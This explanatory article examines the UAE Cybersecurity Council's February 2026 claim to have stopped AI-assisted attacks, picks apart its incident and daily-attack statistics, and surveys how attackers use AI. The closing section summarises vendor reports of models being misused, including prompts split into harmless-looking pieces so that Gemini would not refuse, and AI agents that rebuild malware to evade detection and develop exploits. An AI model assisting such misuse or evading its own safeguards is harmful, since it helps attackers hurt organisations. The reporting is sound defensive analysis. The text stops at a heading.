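# The UAE's February 2026 statement that it stopped AI-assisted cyberattacks on vital sectors

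## What did the UAE announce in February 2026?

On 21 February 2026, the Cybersecurity Council of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced that it had stopped organised cyberattacks "of a terrorist nature" on the country's digital infrastructure and vital sectors. The Council said the attackers had used artificial intelligence (AI) to develop their tools. It did not name the attackers or victims, or say when the attacks took place.

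Three days earlier, on 18 February, the Council's head had said in an interview that there had been 128 confirmed cyber incidents against organisations in the UAE since the start of the year. News reports soon placed the interview and the announcement side by side, and the number 128 is now often cited with the AI claim. But the two had different subjects, and much of the confusion about the episode comes from treating them as one.

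### Who made the announcement

According to the UAE Government, the Cabinet agreed in November 2020 to establish the Cybersecurity Council, a federal body, to develop a national cybersecurity strategy, contribute to the legal framework on cybercrime and set up a national plan for responding to incidents. The Cabinet appointed the Council's chairman, Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, as Head of Cyber Security for the UAE Government that same year. According to *Mohamed Al Kuwaiti*, a short official profile from the World Economic Forum, he has legal authority over every aspect of securing the country's cyberspace. So when the Council reports that the national defences worked, it is reporting on its own area of responsibility.

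The UAE made the announcement through the Emirates News Agency (WAM), its official news service since the 1970s. WAM now operates under the federal National Media Authority. Most Emirati media belong to the government or to groups with ties to it, and the law permits censorship of content critical of the government. Local newspapers were unlikely to check the claim, and they printed WAM's text with few changes.

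### The statement, claim by claim

The Council first addressed the attackers' aim, describing "an attempt to destabilise the nation and disrupt essential services" in the English text, which *UAE Cybersecurity Council announces systematic terrorist cyberattacks targeting vital sectors thwarted* (Aletihad, 2026) reproduces in full. It offered no evidence for this aim, and motive is hard to infer from a blocked attack. An intruder caught at the edge of a water company's network may have wanted money, documents or a shutdown, and the early technical traces can look much the same in each case.

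"Vital sectors" is the Council's phrase for the services a country depends on, roughly what other governments call critical infrastructure. The Council did not say which sectors it meant, and the official lists differ. The UAE Government's 2019 cybersecurity strategy lists nine: energy, information and communication technology, government, electricity and water, finance and insurance, emergency services, health, transport, and food and agriculture. The Council's 2023 policy on critical information infrastructure covers ten, according to *Mission Critical* (2024), a summary by the law firm Al Tamimi & Company. That list includes education and space but not emergency services, and the Council can add any other sector, so the term could in principle cover both a nuclear plant and a university.

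The Council then named the techniques: attempts to infiltrate networks, ransomware and phishing. Infiltration, or intrusion, is unauthorised entry into an organisation's computers, often with a stolen password or through an unrepaired software flaw. Ransomware encrypts the victim's data so that the attacker can demand payment for unlocking it. Phishing messages trick people into revealing passwords or running harmful software.

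These techniques often belong to a single operation. An employee receives a false message and types a password into a copy of the company's login page. The attackers use that password to enter, look for the important servers, and start the ransomware once they reach them. But the three techniques could also be the work of separate, unconnected gangs. The Council called the attacks "organised" without saying whether it had seen one campaign or several. It also did not mention a ransom demand. Ransomware fits an aim of disruption, since a port or hospital with locked computers may stop working whether or not anyone wants money, but it is also a very common crime.

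The Arabic original is a little clearer about phishing than the translation. In WAM's *"الأمن السيبراني" يعلن إحباط هجمات سيبرانية ممنهجة ذات طابع إرهابي استهدفت قطاعات*, the word "attempts" applies to breaking into networks and spreading ransomware, while the phishing is described as operations that targeted "national platforms", a term the Council did not define. This suggests that the attackers did send phishing messages. Defenders can still stop such a campaign after that by filtering the messages, taking down the fake login page or cancelling a stolen password before anyone uses it.

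The Council said in half a sentence that the attacks involved AI "to develop sophisticated offensive tools". Taken literally, this means that people used AI to make the tools they attacked with. The Council did not claim that an AI system picked targets or carried out an intrusion by itself, which would be a much larger claim. Its wording could cover anything from a criminal asking a chatbot to repair a faulty script to a team producing new malicious software in quantity. The Council named no AI model or product. It did not say whether the tools were used for the phishing, the intrusions or the ransomware, or explain how its analysts could tell that AI had played a part.

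The Council's broadest conclusion, based on the use of AI, was that the attacks reflected "a qualitative shift in the methods employed by terrorist groups". Many reports quoted the phrase, but its wording is partly the translator's. The Arabic is *tatawwur naw'i*, literally "qualitative development", and the tools are described as "complex" in the Arabic but "sophisticated" in the English. Khaleej Times' *UAE foils organised terrorist cyberattack targeting vital sectors* (2026) credits the same agency but uses "complex offensive tools" and "a significant evolution", which sounds less like a break with the past.

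However it is worded, this is a claim about change, but the Council gave nothing to compare the new attacks with. Al Kuwaiti's interview of 18 February, which WAM also distributed and which appears in Aletihad's *71.4% of cyber threats targeting UAE state-sponsored* (2026), does not provide a comparison either. He discussed AI in disinformation, deepfakes (fabricated but realistic videos) and regulating AI to limit misuse, but did not mention attackers using AI to build tools. The public texts do not show whether the Council learned of the tools in the three days between the interview and the statement, or already knew and kept the news for a separate announcement.

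Finally, the Council said that the "national cyber system" had "successfully thwarted" the attacks. It added that keeping people safe, guarding their data and keeping essential services running "remain top priorities", which is a statement of policy that readers could easily mistake for a report of results. The Council did not say that no intruder had entered a network, that no data had leaked or that every service had kept running. It may well have meant all of this by "thwarted", but an official could also use the word if intruders got inside and defenders expelled them before the ransomware ran.

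### What the Council left out

The Council did not say how many attacks there were or when they happened, so they could have taken place that week or months before. It did not identify the victims, even by sector, and it blamed only unnamed "terrorist groups". In November 2026 its head spoke of 40 such groups (Ali, *UAE uncovers 40 terrorist groups as hackers target homes and critical infrastructure*). The Council credited "national and international entities" and "advanced international technical expertise" with helping the defence, but did not name these partners, who might have been able to confirm its account.

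The Council also did not name the ransomware or publish indicators of compromise, which are traces such as file fingerprints or server addresses that help other defenders recognise the same attack. Some of this reticence is normal, because a government may not want to embarrass a victim or let attackers know what its analysts have seen. Still, The Cyber Express, a trade publication, concluded two days later that without evidence linking the attacks to specific groups "independent verification remains impossible".

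### A week before the war

The UAE made its announcement while Iran and the United States were negotiating over Iran's nuclear programme and American forces were gathering in the region. PBS News' *A timeline of tensions over Iran's nuclear program* (2026) lists indirect talks in Oman on 6 February and talks in Geneva on 17 February, the day Iran said it had temporarily closed the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage out of the Persian Gulf. The next round was due on 26 February. During these weeks, President Donald Trump suggested that he was considering a limited strike to force a deal (Davenport, *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks*, 2026).

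The Council did not mention any of this on 21 February. Al Kuwaiti had come closer to mentioning it in his interview, where he said that regional tensions, "diplomatic friction" and AI-enabled disinformation had increased rumours about the UAE and mobilised hacktivists (hackers who act for a political cause).

On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran struck back at Israel, at American bases and at Gulf states. Fortune (2026) reported that daily attempted cyberattacks against the UAE later rose from about 200,000 to as many as 700,000. The Council made its February announcement a week before the first strikes, when a deal still seemed possible, though readers now may mistake it for part of the war.

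### How the story spread

News outlets republished WAM's text quickly, often unchanged. Khaleej Times had it online at 9:51 that evening and Aletihad at 9:58. The next day an Indian news agency distributed it word for word, and The Tribune's *UAE Cybersecurity Council announces systematic terrorist cyberattacks targeting vital sectors thwarted* carries it with a notice that the newspaper accepts no responsibility for its accuracy. Reuters' *UAE foils cyber attacks, state news agency says* (Elimam and Maher, 2026) cut the story to two paragraphs, dropped the word "terrorist" and pointed out that WAM had not said who was to blame.

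Other journalists sometimes added details that the Council had not given. *UAE claims it stopped ‘terrorist’ ransomware attack*, by Greig for The Record, a news site owned by the cybersecurity firm Recorded Future, described a single ransomware attack "this weekend". The Council had described several attacks, of which ransomware was one part, and the weekend was only when it announced them. Greig asked the Council for comment, but it did not respond. SC Media repeated the weekend date from The Record. In Egypt, Sada El-Balad's *الإمارات تعلن إحباط هجمات إلكترونية إرهابية استهدفت البنية التحتية الرقمية* said that response teams had isolated the targeted systems and prevented any effect on public services or users' data, none of which is in WAM's text.

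Some reports also included other messages from the Council. The Media Line's *UAE Says It Foiled Cyber Attacks Targeting Digital Infrastructure and Vital Sectors* (2026) and The Cyber Express's report both added advice to residents on donating safely online during Ramadan, which had just begun. They therefore covered everyday charity fraud alongside an alleged attempt to destabilise a country. WAM's text does not mention Ramadan.

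The interview of 18 February caused more confusion. The National's *UAE foils AI-powered 'terrorist cyber attacks' on vital sectors* followed the news with Al Kuwaiti's remark that the UAE faces 90,000 to 200,000 breach attempts a day, and described many of them as "state-sponsored". In Pakistan, The Express Tribune (2026) added his figure that 71.4 per cent of the hacking groups the Council tracks work for or with governments. The Council did not blame a foreign government for the attacks it stopped, but a reader of either article could conclude that it had, because both mention terrorist groups and state hackers within a few lines.

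Bloomberg introduced the number 128 into coverage of the statement. Its report ran in Malaysia as The Star's *UAE says it foiled a wave of cyberattacks on vital sectors* (2026) and in the American trade press in Insurance Journal (2026). It opened with "a series of AI-backed cyberattacks" and noted that the authorities had not said how many there were. The closing paragraph gave the figure of 128 "confirmed cyber threat incidents" from the interview. Bloomberg dated the figure correctly and did not link it to AI, but readers can easily mistake it for the missing count and conclude that there were 128 AI-assisted attacks.

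Neither announcement supports that reading. Al Kuwaiti counted confirmed incidents of every kind since the start of January. Website defacement was the largest group, and he linked none of the incidents to AI. On 21 February the Council gave no count and did not mention his. Some or all of the attacks it described may be among the 128 he counted, or they may have come after he spoke. They also don't fit easily into his total, which includes data leaks and breaches, because the Council said it had stopped the attacks it announced.

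## What do the 128 incidents and the daily attack counts measure?

In his interview of 18 February, Al Kuwaiti reported 128 confirmed incidents since the start of the year and 90,000 to 200,000 breach attempts a day. The incidents are separate cases, each with a target. The breach attempts are hostile or suspicious contacts that automatic defences log, whether or not they could have done any harm.

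Al Kuwaiti did not publish the list of cases, and the Council has not defined either term. But the percentages he gave in the interview are enough to infer much about the 128 incidents.

### Rebuilding the list

Aletihad's English text of the interview gives each type of incident as a share of the total. Each share multiplied by 128 is very close to a whole number, and the six whole numbers add up to 128. The Council has not explained how it uses the labels, so the last column gives the usual meaning of each one.

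| Type of incident | Published share | Incidents | Usual meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website defacement | 38.3% | 49 | Someone replaces a site's pages with a message of their own |
| Data leak | 25.8% | 33 | Private data becomes public |
| Data breach | 13.3% | 17 | Someone gets into a system and takes data |
| Initial access | 10.2% | 13 | Someone obtains a working way into a network, often to sell it |
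| Ransomware | 7.8% | 10 | Someone encrypts the victim's data and demands payment |
| Denial of service | 4.7% | 6 | Someone floods a site with traffic until it slows or fails |

This is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Only about one in eight percentages with one decimal place corresponds to a whole number of cases out of 128, yet all six do. So do the three figures Al Kuwaiti gave for the channels attackers used to coordinate. He put 49.2 per cent of incidents (63 cases) on the messaging app Telegram, 40.6 per cent (52) on the open web, meaning ordinary forums and marketplaces, and 10.2 per cent (13) on the dark web, which people reach through the anonymity software Tor. These counts also add up to 128.

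Each incident therefore has one type and one channel, although real attacks often fit more than one type. A ransomware gang may buy access to a network, copy the files, encrypt them and then publish the copies when the victim refuses to pay, which would fit four of the six types. Whoever compiled the list had to choose one, so some of the ten ransomware cases may also have involved leaks. It is also unclear how the Council distinguishes a leak from a breach.

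The figures for sectors are less complete. Government administration, at 9.4 per cent, and financial services and banking, at 9.3 per cent, each work out to 12 of the 128 incidents. Twelve is 9.375 per cent of 128, which becomes 9.4 if rounded and 9.3 if the extra digits are dropped, and no other whole number of incidents comes close. Al Kuwaiti ranked government first, but the two sectors probably tied.

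Real estate followed with 7 incidents, construction and engineering with 6, and professional services and transport with 5 each. Hospitality, education and marketing had 4 each. Luxury goods and jewellery, architecture and planning, and management consulting had 3 each. The sectors Al Kuwaiti named account for 68 incidents. The other 60, nearly half of the total, were in sectors he did not name or perhaps had no sector.

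Energy, water and health are not among the published sectors. Al Kuwaiti was listing the most targeted sectors in descending order, so each of the three probably had no more than three incidents. The 128 incidents are therefore a poor description of attacks on vital sectors, although a single intrusion at a power company could matter more than all 49 defacements. Of the 68 incidents with a known sector, only the 29 in government, finance and transport fall clearly within the nine sectors of the government's 2019 cybersecurity strategy. More than half of the 68 hit businesses such as estate agents, builders, hotels and jewellers.

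These breakdowns don't show how many incidents involved AI. AI could have played a part in any of the six types, for instance by writing the message that tricked an employee into giving up a password. On 3 February, Al Kuwaiti told a meeting on Gulf finance that some attackers were using AI agents for whole sequences of tasks, from creating malicious software to extortion, according to *UAE cyber systems block 90,000 attacks on World Governments Summit* (Ata, 2026). He gave no number for such attacks then or on 18 February.

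### Confirmed, or only recorded?

The word "confirmed" appears only in the English version. The Arabic version, WAM's *71.4 % من التهديدات السيبرانية المستهدِفة للإمارات خلفها جهات مدعومة من دول* (2026), reports that 128 "cyber threat incidents" were recorded in the UAE. It includes attempts to breach government bodies among them, which the English version lists as "government breaches".

A confirmed breach is one that someone has verified. A recorded threat incident might be only a log entry, and an attempted breach may have failed. WAM issued both texts on the same day, and the Council has not said which is more exact. "128 recorded incidents" is the safer description because both versions support it.

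### Did the list come from hackers' own posts?

The Council has not said how it compiled its list of 128 incidents, but the breakdown suggests that much of the list came from what hackers posted online.

The first clue is that Al Kuwaiti named a channel for every incident. A company that finds an intruder in its network can often tell which computer the intruder used first and which files they took, but it usually doesn't know whether the attackers planned it on Telegram or in a forum. An analyst who learns of an attack from a Telegram post always has a channel to record, but that channel is where the post appeared, which is not quite the same as where the attackers "coordinated".

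The types of incident support the same conclusion, because hackers advertise all six. They boast of defacements and of sites they have knocked offline, offer stolen data and network access for sale, and name ransomware victims to press them to pay. Phishing is missing, though it is one of the most common ways into a network and the Council included it in its own announcement three days later. Hackers gain little by announcing that they have sent a phishing email. There is also no category for infections with other malicious software or for misuse by employees, both of which an organisation's internal records would normally contain.

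Commercial threat-intelligence feeds, which security teams buy to learn of new attacks and leaks, use this kind of material. One of them, FalconFeeds, gathers reports of ransomware, breaches and access for sale from more than 40 sources, including Telegram, the dark web and sites where gangs publish stolen files. Product text for FalconFeeds in a designer's online portfolio, a weak source, lists the surface web, Tor and Telegram as the places it monitors, and these are Al Kuwaiti's three channels. According to the same text, the information consists of what "threat actors" have posted, with false positives removed. FalconFeeds' *The Rising Tide of Cyber Threats Against Saudi Arabia and UAE* covers four of the Council's six types: denial of service, defacement, data breaches and sales of initial access.

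Other tallies look similar to the UAE's, though not identical. In one week's count of 2,896 attacks worldwide, the risk firm Thomas Murray put almost all of them under data leaks, denial of service or ransomware, and ranked government as the most targeted sector. But denial of service made up about 35 per cent of that count and less than 5 per cent of the UAE's. The security company CYFIRMA looked at hackers' dark-web posts about Emirati businesses. Its *Cyber Threat Landscape Report* put airlines third, behind government and finance, which Al Kuwaiti also put at the top. This agreement is weak evidence by itself, because governments and banks come near the top of many such lists, however people compile them.

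The Council had already issued alerts based on hackers' Telegram posts. In February 2024, *Attack Campaign Against UAE* (UAE Cyber Security Council, 2024) warned organisations about a video in which a group named "LulzSec Muslims" promised to target Emirati sites and servers. Six weeks later, *Threat Alert Notification* (UAE Cyber Security Council, 2024) relayed another group's Telegram claim that it had attacked the government's digital infrastructure. By April 2026 the authorities were watching about 5,000 Telegram channels, according to *UAE faces 800,000 cyberattacks daily despite lull* (Ata, 2026).

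Some posts also date from the right period. On 13 January 2026 the ransomware gang Nova announced that it had attacked Dubai Air Wing, an airline with ties to the UAE government, and threatened to publish employee and financial records. DeXpose's *Nova Ransomware Group Strikes Dubai Air Wing* (2026) based its report on the gang's announcement. The attack may or may not be one of the Council's ten ransomware cases. Another entry, SOCRadar's *The Most Massive Hack Operation in UAE History*, shows that a feed may list a victim on little information. Its title is the hackers' boast, the industry is "Other" and the status is "Claimed". If the Council's list contains entries like this, they might explain some of the 60 incidents without a named sector.

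However, Al Kuwaiti said that responders had handled every incident under the same national procedures and contained it quickly, which they could hardly have done without contacting the victims. He also described a national operations centre that collects alerts from other centres around the country. The Council's analysts may have started with a post and then checked it, or they may have already known of an incident and added the post to the file. The inference explains the published categories well, but it does not show that the Council accepted hackers' claims without checking.

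If the list was built from hackers' public posts, its count could be too high, because hackers exaggerate and sometimes present old data as newly stolen. It could also be too low, because spies and patient criminals have good reason to keep quiet. Such a list would be particularly likely to miss state-sponsored intrusions, which makes the best-known percentage from the interview rather surprising.

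### What the 71.4 per cent refers to

WAM reported in a headline on 18 February that 71.4 per cent of cyber threats targeting the UAE were state-sponsored. Many readers probably took this to mean that governments were behind seven attacks in ten, as some journalists did. *Most digital and disinformation threats against UAE are state sponsored* (Combs, 2026), for example, gave 71.4 per cent as the share of attacks.

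Later in WAM's text, Al Kuwaiti explained that the figure describes hacking groups. The Council was tracking 21 groups, of which 15 (71.4 per cent) were state-sponsored, 3 were criminal and 3 were hacktivist. He did not name any of them.

The share of attacks that were state-sponsored can't be inferred from the share of groups that were. If one hacktivist group had defaced all 49 websites, it would count as one group but 49 incidents. A state-sponsored group that carried out no attacks in January or February would still count among the 21. Al Kuwaiti said state-sponsored groups had carried out "a significant proportion" of the attacks, but he gave no figure. The incident types give little reason to think the proportion was as high as 71 per cent, since defacement, the largest category, is typical of hacktivists.

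Even as a share of groups, the percentage depends on which attackers are included. Besides the 21 groups, Al Kuwaiti mentioned 60 "hacktivist and cybercriminal actors". With them included, the 15 state-sponsored groups make up roughly a fifth of about 80 groups and individuals. Ata reported that by late April Al Kuwaiti was speaking of 350 organised groups, 320 amateur hackers and 120 entities with links to malicious software. The number of attackers is unlikely to have risen tenfold in two months, even with a war in between, so the Council had probably begun to count them differently.

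The geographical figures have the same weakness. Al Kuwaiti said that 66.7 per cent of state-sponsored groups came from Asia and 14.3 per cent from Europe, with the rest Middle Eastern or "cross-regional". These shares match 14, 3 and 4 groups out of 21. They don't fit 15 groups, because two out of 15 would be 13.3 per cent, so they appear to cover all 21, including the criminals and hacktivists. He also named South America as a main origin of attacks but gave no share for it, and Combs's report says South Africa instead.

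### If all attempts failed, where did the leaks come from?

Al Kuwaiti said that the defences stopped all of the daily breach attempts, with no effect on services or data security. Immediately afterwards, he gave the total of 128 incidents, which includes 33 data leaks and 17 data breaches. If those 50 incidents happened as labelled, someone's data was not secure. Defacement and initial access, in their ordinary sense, also mean that an attacker got past a defence. These four types make up 112 of the 128 incidents.

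Three explanations could reconcile the two statements. He may have meant that the defences stopped every attempt on the networks the Council itself watches, while the leaks came from private companies outside them. "Thwarted" may also cover attacks that responders contained after they had begun, as in the announcement of 21 February. Or some of the leaks may have been false claims by hackers, in which case the data was safe but the incidents were not confirmed. The Council has not said which explanation is right.

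Al Kuwaiti has sometimes claimed that the UAE stops most attacks rather than all of them, which is much easier to reconcile with a list of leaks. In February 2025, he said both that the country could counter "most" attacks before they occurred and that it deterred all attacks on key sectors, according to Emirates 24|7's *50,000 electronic attacks countered daily by UAE Cybersecurity Council* (2025). In late March 2026, during the war, he said that the national defences were detecting and containing most threats, according to Ata's *UAE faces up to 700,000 cyberattacks a day amid regional tensions*.

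### What counts as a breach attempt

Automated programs constantly probe anything connected to the internet. Running on rented or hijacked computers, they work through millions of addresses, test each for an open service and try common passwords wherever they find a login page. James Brine's *Weekly Report for 2026-04-24 to 2026-05-01* (2026), published on a personal website, lists about 88,000 attacking addresses from 182 countries in one week. Over 60,000 of them targeted SSH, the standard way to log in to a server remotely.

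Defences log all this activity as they block it. A firewall logs each connection it refuses, a login system each wrong password, and a mail filter each message it discards for a suspicious link. Across a country's ministries, banks and utilities, these entries will easily add up to hundreds of thousands a day.

The total depends heavily on the unit counted. Suppose one computer tries 500 passwords on each of ten government servers. An analyst could report this as 5,000 attempts, ten attacks or one attacker. A phishing email to 3,000 employees could likewise be reported as 3,000 blocked messages or one campaign. The Council has not said which unit it uses.

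It did once give a breakdown. In January 2025 it said that the country faced more than 200,000 "terrorist" cyberattacks a day, and WAM reported its figures by type. Malicious software made up 22 per cent, scanning and login attempts 15 per cent, unauthorised access 15 per cent, phishing 10 per cent, and web attacks and illegal activity 11 per cent. The largest category, at 27 per cent, was misconfiguration, which means setting up a system badly, for example by leaving a database open to the internet. An attacker can exploit such a mistake, but the mistake is not itself an attack. The same announcement also listed the most dangerous methods, with shares that add up to 118 per cent, so either some of those categories overlap or the figures contain an error.

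Security teams normally distinguish events from incidents. An event is anything observable that happens on a system, including an employee's routine login. An incident is one or more related events that break security rules, or seriously threaten to, so that someone has to respond. Most of what the Council calls breach attempts would be only events. They are hostile or suspicious, but the defences handle them without anyone having to respond.

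Researchers who study attacks often use a stricter definition. CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, maintains a database of what it calls cyber events, though its definition is closer to what others call an incident. To be included, an unauthorised effort, "single or cumulative", must achieve "a discernible effect on a target". A month of password guessing against one bank would therefore be at most one entry, even if it involved millions of guesses.

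### How many attempts for each incident?

At 90,000 to 200,000 attempts a day, the UAE would have recorded between 4.4 million and 9.8 million attempts in the 49 days from 1 January to 18 February. Dividing those totals by the 128 incidents gives one incident for every 34,000 to 77,000 attempts.

The ratio of incidents to daily attempts shows how much more common attempts are, but not how well the country's defences work. It would be a failure rate, and a very low one, only if the 128 incidents were the attempts that got through, and nothing in the interview establishes this. If analysts found many of the incidents on Telegram, those incidents came from a different source than the count of attempts. A defacement of a small hotel's website might never appear in the national count, and a leak that surfaced in January might have begun with a password stolen the previous summer.

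The Council's list for early 2026 works out at fewer than three incidents a day. Mastercard's *UAE Threat Landscape* reports over 17,000 cyberattacks on the UAE in 2025, or about 47 a day. In October 2025, Al Kuwaiti gave a figure of nearly 150,000 attacks a day, a rate that would exceed Mastercard's total for the year in less than three hours. Ata reported that on 3 February 2026 Al Kuwaiti also mentioned more than 20,000 cybercrime cases, without specifying a period. All of these figures may be correct, since each uses a different definition of what to count.

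### The daily counts before and after the war began

The Council's daily figures already varied widely before 2026. In January 2025 it announced more than 200,000 attacks a day, but about four weeks later Al Kuwaiti told WAM that the average was over 50,000. The January figure was for "strategic sectors" and Emirates 24|7 described the later one as for "key sectors", so a difference in scope doesn't clearly explain the gap. Ata's *UAE faces nearly 150,000 cyberattacks everyday* reported that in October he put the figure at nearly 150,000 and said it could more than double in times of tension. In early February 2026 he said that the defences had blocked 90,000 attacks on the networks of one conference, the World Governments Summit, and two weeks later he gave the same number as his lower daily figure for the whole country.

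The National's *Iranian cyber attacks move from disruptive to complex threats in Gulf* (2026) reported in April that, by Al Kuwaiti's account, daily attacks had tripled from 200,000 to 600,000 since the war began on 28 February. The 200,000 figure is the top of his February range, and the increase from the bottom would be nearly sevenfold. Later in April he put the number at 800,000 a day even in calm periods, and in August at 600,000, according to Ata's *UAE blocks 600,000 cyberattacks daily*.

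On 20 October the Council announced that it had dealt with about 750,000 attempted attacks. This figure is a total for a longer period rather than a daily count. WAM's Arabic report, *مجلس الأمن السيبراني يعلن التصدي لنحو 750 ألف محاولة هجوم*, gives the period as "the past period", and Khaleej Times' *UAE foils around 750,000 cyberattacks targeting sectors including energy, education* (2026) gives it as "recent months". Rasheed's *UAE faces over 800,000 cyberattacks daily*, published ten days earlier, repeated a figure the Council had given in May.

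At a cybersecurity conference, Al Kuwaiti gave the September figure in the table below, 640,000 attacks in one day (Khaleej Times, *UAE energy, aviation sectors key target for cyberattacks, official says*, 2026). The government gave the November figure while awarding a medal to the national cybersecurity team (Khaleej Times, *700,000 cyberattacks a day*, 2026).

| When officials gave the figure (2026) | Number of attacks or attempts | What it covers | Source |
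|---|---|---|---|
| 18 February | 90,000 to 200,000 | Each day | Aletihad |
| Late March | 500,000 to 700,000 | Each day | Ata |
| Early April | 600,000 | Level since the war began, up from 200,000 | The National |
| 20 April | About 800,000 | Each day, even in calm periods | Ata |
| May | Over 800,000 | Each day in "recent months" | Rasheed |
| 11 August | About 600,000 | Each day | Ata |
| 15 September | 640,000 | One day, date not given | Khaleej Times |
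| 20 October | About 750,000 | Total for "recent months" | Khaleej Times |
| 9 November | 700,000 | Daily average, period not given | Khaleej Times |

Officials consistently, and plausibly, reported far more hostile traffic after the war began than before it. Hacktivists tend to become active when a conflict breaks out, and flooding or scanning websites takes little effort. The size of the increase is much less certain. A count of blocked attempts also goes up when more organisations connect their systems to the national centre, or when analysts set their software to flag more kinds of behaviour. Both are normal wartime precautions, and the Council has published nothing that would distinguish their effect on the count from a real rise in attacks.

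The smaller changes are even harder to interpret. The apparent fall from 800,000 in the spring to 600,000 in August could be a real decline, a change of method or rounding. The September figure of 640,000 for a single day may not be a peak, because it is below the average of 700,000 that the government announced in November. At 600,000 blocked attacks a day, the defences would reach the Council's October total of 750,000 in about 30 hours, yet that total covers several months. It must count something narrower, perhaps attempts that analysts judged to be serious, but the Council did not explain it.

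Reporters have added at least one error. In August, Ata converted 600,000 attacks a day into 416 every second, including in the headline. The correct rate is about 416 a minute, or seven a second.

In its October announcement, the Council itself cautioned that more detected attempts do not necessarily mean successful breaches, but reflect how good the country is at finding threats. Because better detection can raise the count, a rise is also weak evidence of a growing danger. The Council included AI-assisted attacks among the 750,000 but did not say how many there were.

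## How does AI help attackers with intrusion, phishing and ransomware?

In the English text of its announcement, the Council referred to the "exploitation of artificial intelligence technologies to develop sophisticated offensive tools". An offensive tool is any program an attacker uses, from a scanner that looks for login pages to the ransomware that locks a victim's files. Such tools can involve AI in very different ways. Someone may ask an AI model to write or repair a tool, which then runs like any other software. The tool may contact an AI model while running and act on the answers. Or the tool may itself be an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal by running other programs, reading the results and choosing the next step.

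The Council's description best fits attacks that used AI-written software. That would make them AI-assisted attacks, in which people use AI for part of the work, such as writing code or messages. In an AI-agent attack, the AI system carries out a series of steps with little human direction.

Most public evidence about AI-assisted attacks comes from companies that sell AI models or cloud computing, chiefly Google, Amazon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. These companies can see misuse that nobody else sees, but they also have an interest in appearing vigilant, and outsiders can rarely check their figures.

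### Choosing targets and writing lures

To write a convincing phishing message, an attacker needs to know who works at the target and what messages they would expect. Several groups used Google's Gemini model for this research in late 2025, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 12 February, nine days before the Council's announcement. One group asked it for email addresses and account details, and soon afterwards sent phishing messages to all of those accounts in a campaign against Ukraine and the defence sector. North Korean hackers who pose as recruiters used it to look up job roles and salaries at defence and cybersecurity companies.

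APT42, a hacking group that works for the Iranian government, did much the same. Its members searched for official email addresses and studied their targets' possible business partners to find a believable reason for writing. They also gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that would get a reply. Google wrote that APT42 used other AI models too, but did not name them. UAE officials have separately said that Iran used ChatGPT.

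AI also helps attackers write phishing messages. Poor grammar and odd phrasing used to give many of these messages away, and a model can remove both, in the target's language. This could matter in the UAE, where many organisations work in both Arabic and English. A model can also keep up a friendly exchange over several messages before the attacker sends anything harmful. But Google gave no figures for how many more people fall for messages written this way.

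By May, attackers' research on their targets had become more detailed. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (11 May 2026) describes attackers who asked models to work out the staff hierarchy of large companies, especially in the finance, internal security and human resources departments. One attacker tried to learn the exact make and model of a prominent target's computer.

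Phishing also needs a fake login page. In November 2025 Google found a phishing kit, a ready-made set of such pages, that imitated a large cryptocurrency exchange. Its analysts concluded that someone had probably built it with Lovable AI, a commercial service that makes websites from written descriptions. The kit is an example of an "offensive tool" developed with AI, and making it required no unusual skill.

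### Writing and repairing code

Attackers seem to use AI most often for coding. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to a summary of the study by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3 per cent of the accounts used AI to write malware or other offensive tools. The study covers only attackers whom Anthropic caught, and they may not be typical of attackers in general.

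Much of this work resembles ordinary programming. APT42 used Gemini to find errors in its code, write new code and research ways of exploiting software. A Chinese group used Gemini several days a week for troubleshooting, though the model refused requests that broke Google's rules. If the Council's analysts saw the products of similar work, "sophisticated offensive tools" may mean fairly conventional malware that attackers finished sooner with AI.

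Some attackers have connected their malware to an AI model. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first examples in November 2025 and called the technique "nascent". One later example, which Google named HONESTCUE, sends Gemini a prompt requesting source code, and that code then downloads and runs another harmful program. Each prompt looks harmless by itself, so Gemini is unlikely to refuse it. Google suspected that one person or a small group with modest skills was still testing the malware.

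AI can also help malware avoid detection. Google's analysts found that malware used against Ukrainian organisations contained long stretches of harmless code, probably AI-generated, that served only as camouflage. In one program, this code checked 32 times whether the computer was on daylight saving time.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that a Russian espionage group automated the work of evading detection. The group's AI agents watched for security products that recognised its malware, then altered and rebuilt the malware until those products no longer reacted. The file fingerprints that defenders share are of little use once the file has changed.

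### Finding weaknesses

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software. The most valuable exploits use a zero-day, a flaw for which the software's maker has not yet issued a fix, called a patch. Even after a patch is out, attackers can still use the flaw against anyone who has not installed it.

In its May report, Google Threat Intelligence Group described the first zero-day exploit that it believed was developed with AI. The criminals behind it planned to attack many organisations at once. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular tool for administering computers over the web. An attacker still needed a valid username and password. Google alerted the tool's maker and thinks it may have prevented the exploit's use.

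Google suspected AI partly because of the type of flaw. Traditional scanning software looks for crashes and unsafe handling of input, and this program had neither. Its developer had written in an exception that wrongly trusted certain users, so the code worked exactly as written but defeated its own security check. Language models are relatively good at detecting such contradictions because they can compare what code does with what its author seems to have intended.

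By September, Anthropic had found a more industrial operation, in which a group of Chinese-speaking hackers, at least two of them undergraduates, used AI agents to examine network device software around the clock. The agents proposed possible flaws, wrote exploits for them and tested these on the group's own copies of the products. One such process produced more than a dozen of what Anthropic called "possible" zero-days in a month. The group also confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major security product in its own laboratory.

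AI can more easily help attackers exploit flaws that already have a patch, because the patch shows where to look. An attacker can give a model the code from before and after the fix, along with the release notes, whereas a search for unknown flaws has to examine far more code. Google gave this explanation in its November report, according to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*. Defenders therefore have less time to install patches. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* describes a campaign against hundreds of organisations that was under way four days after two flaws in PaperCut, a print-management product, became known. The security company GreyNoise judged that the attackers had probably used AI.

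Many AI-written exploits don't work. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that hundreds of useless exploits appeared online after the makers of PHP, a programming language used by many websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October. Defenders still had to check them.

### Moving through a network and demanding money

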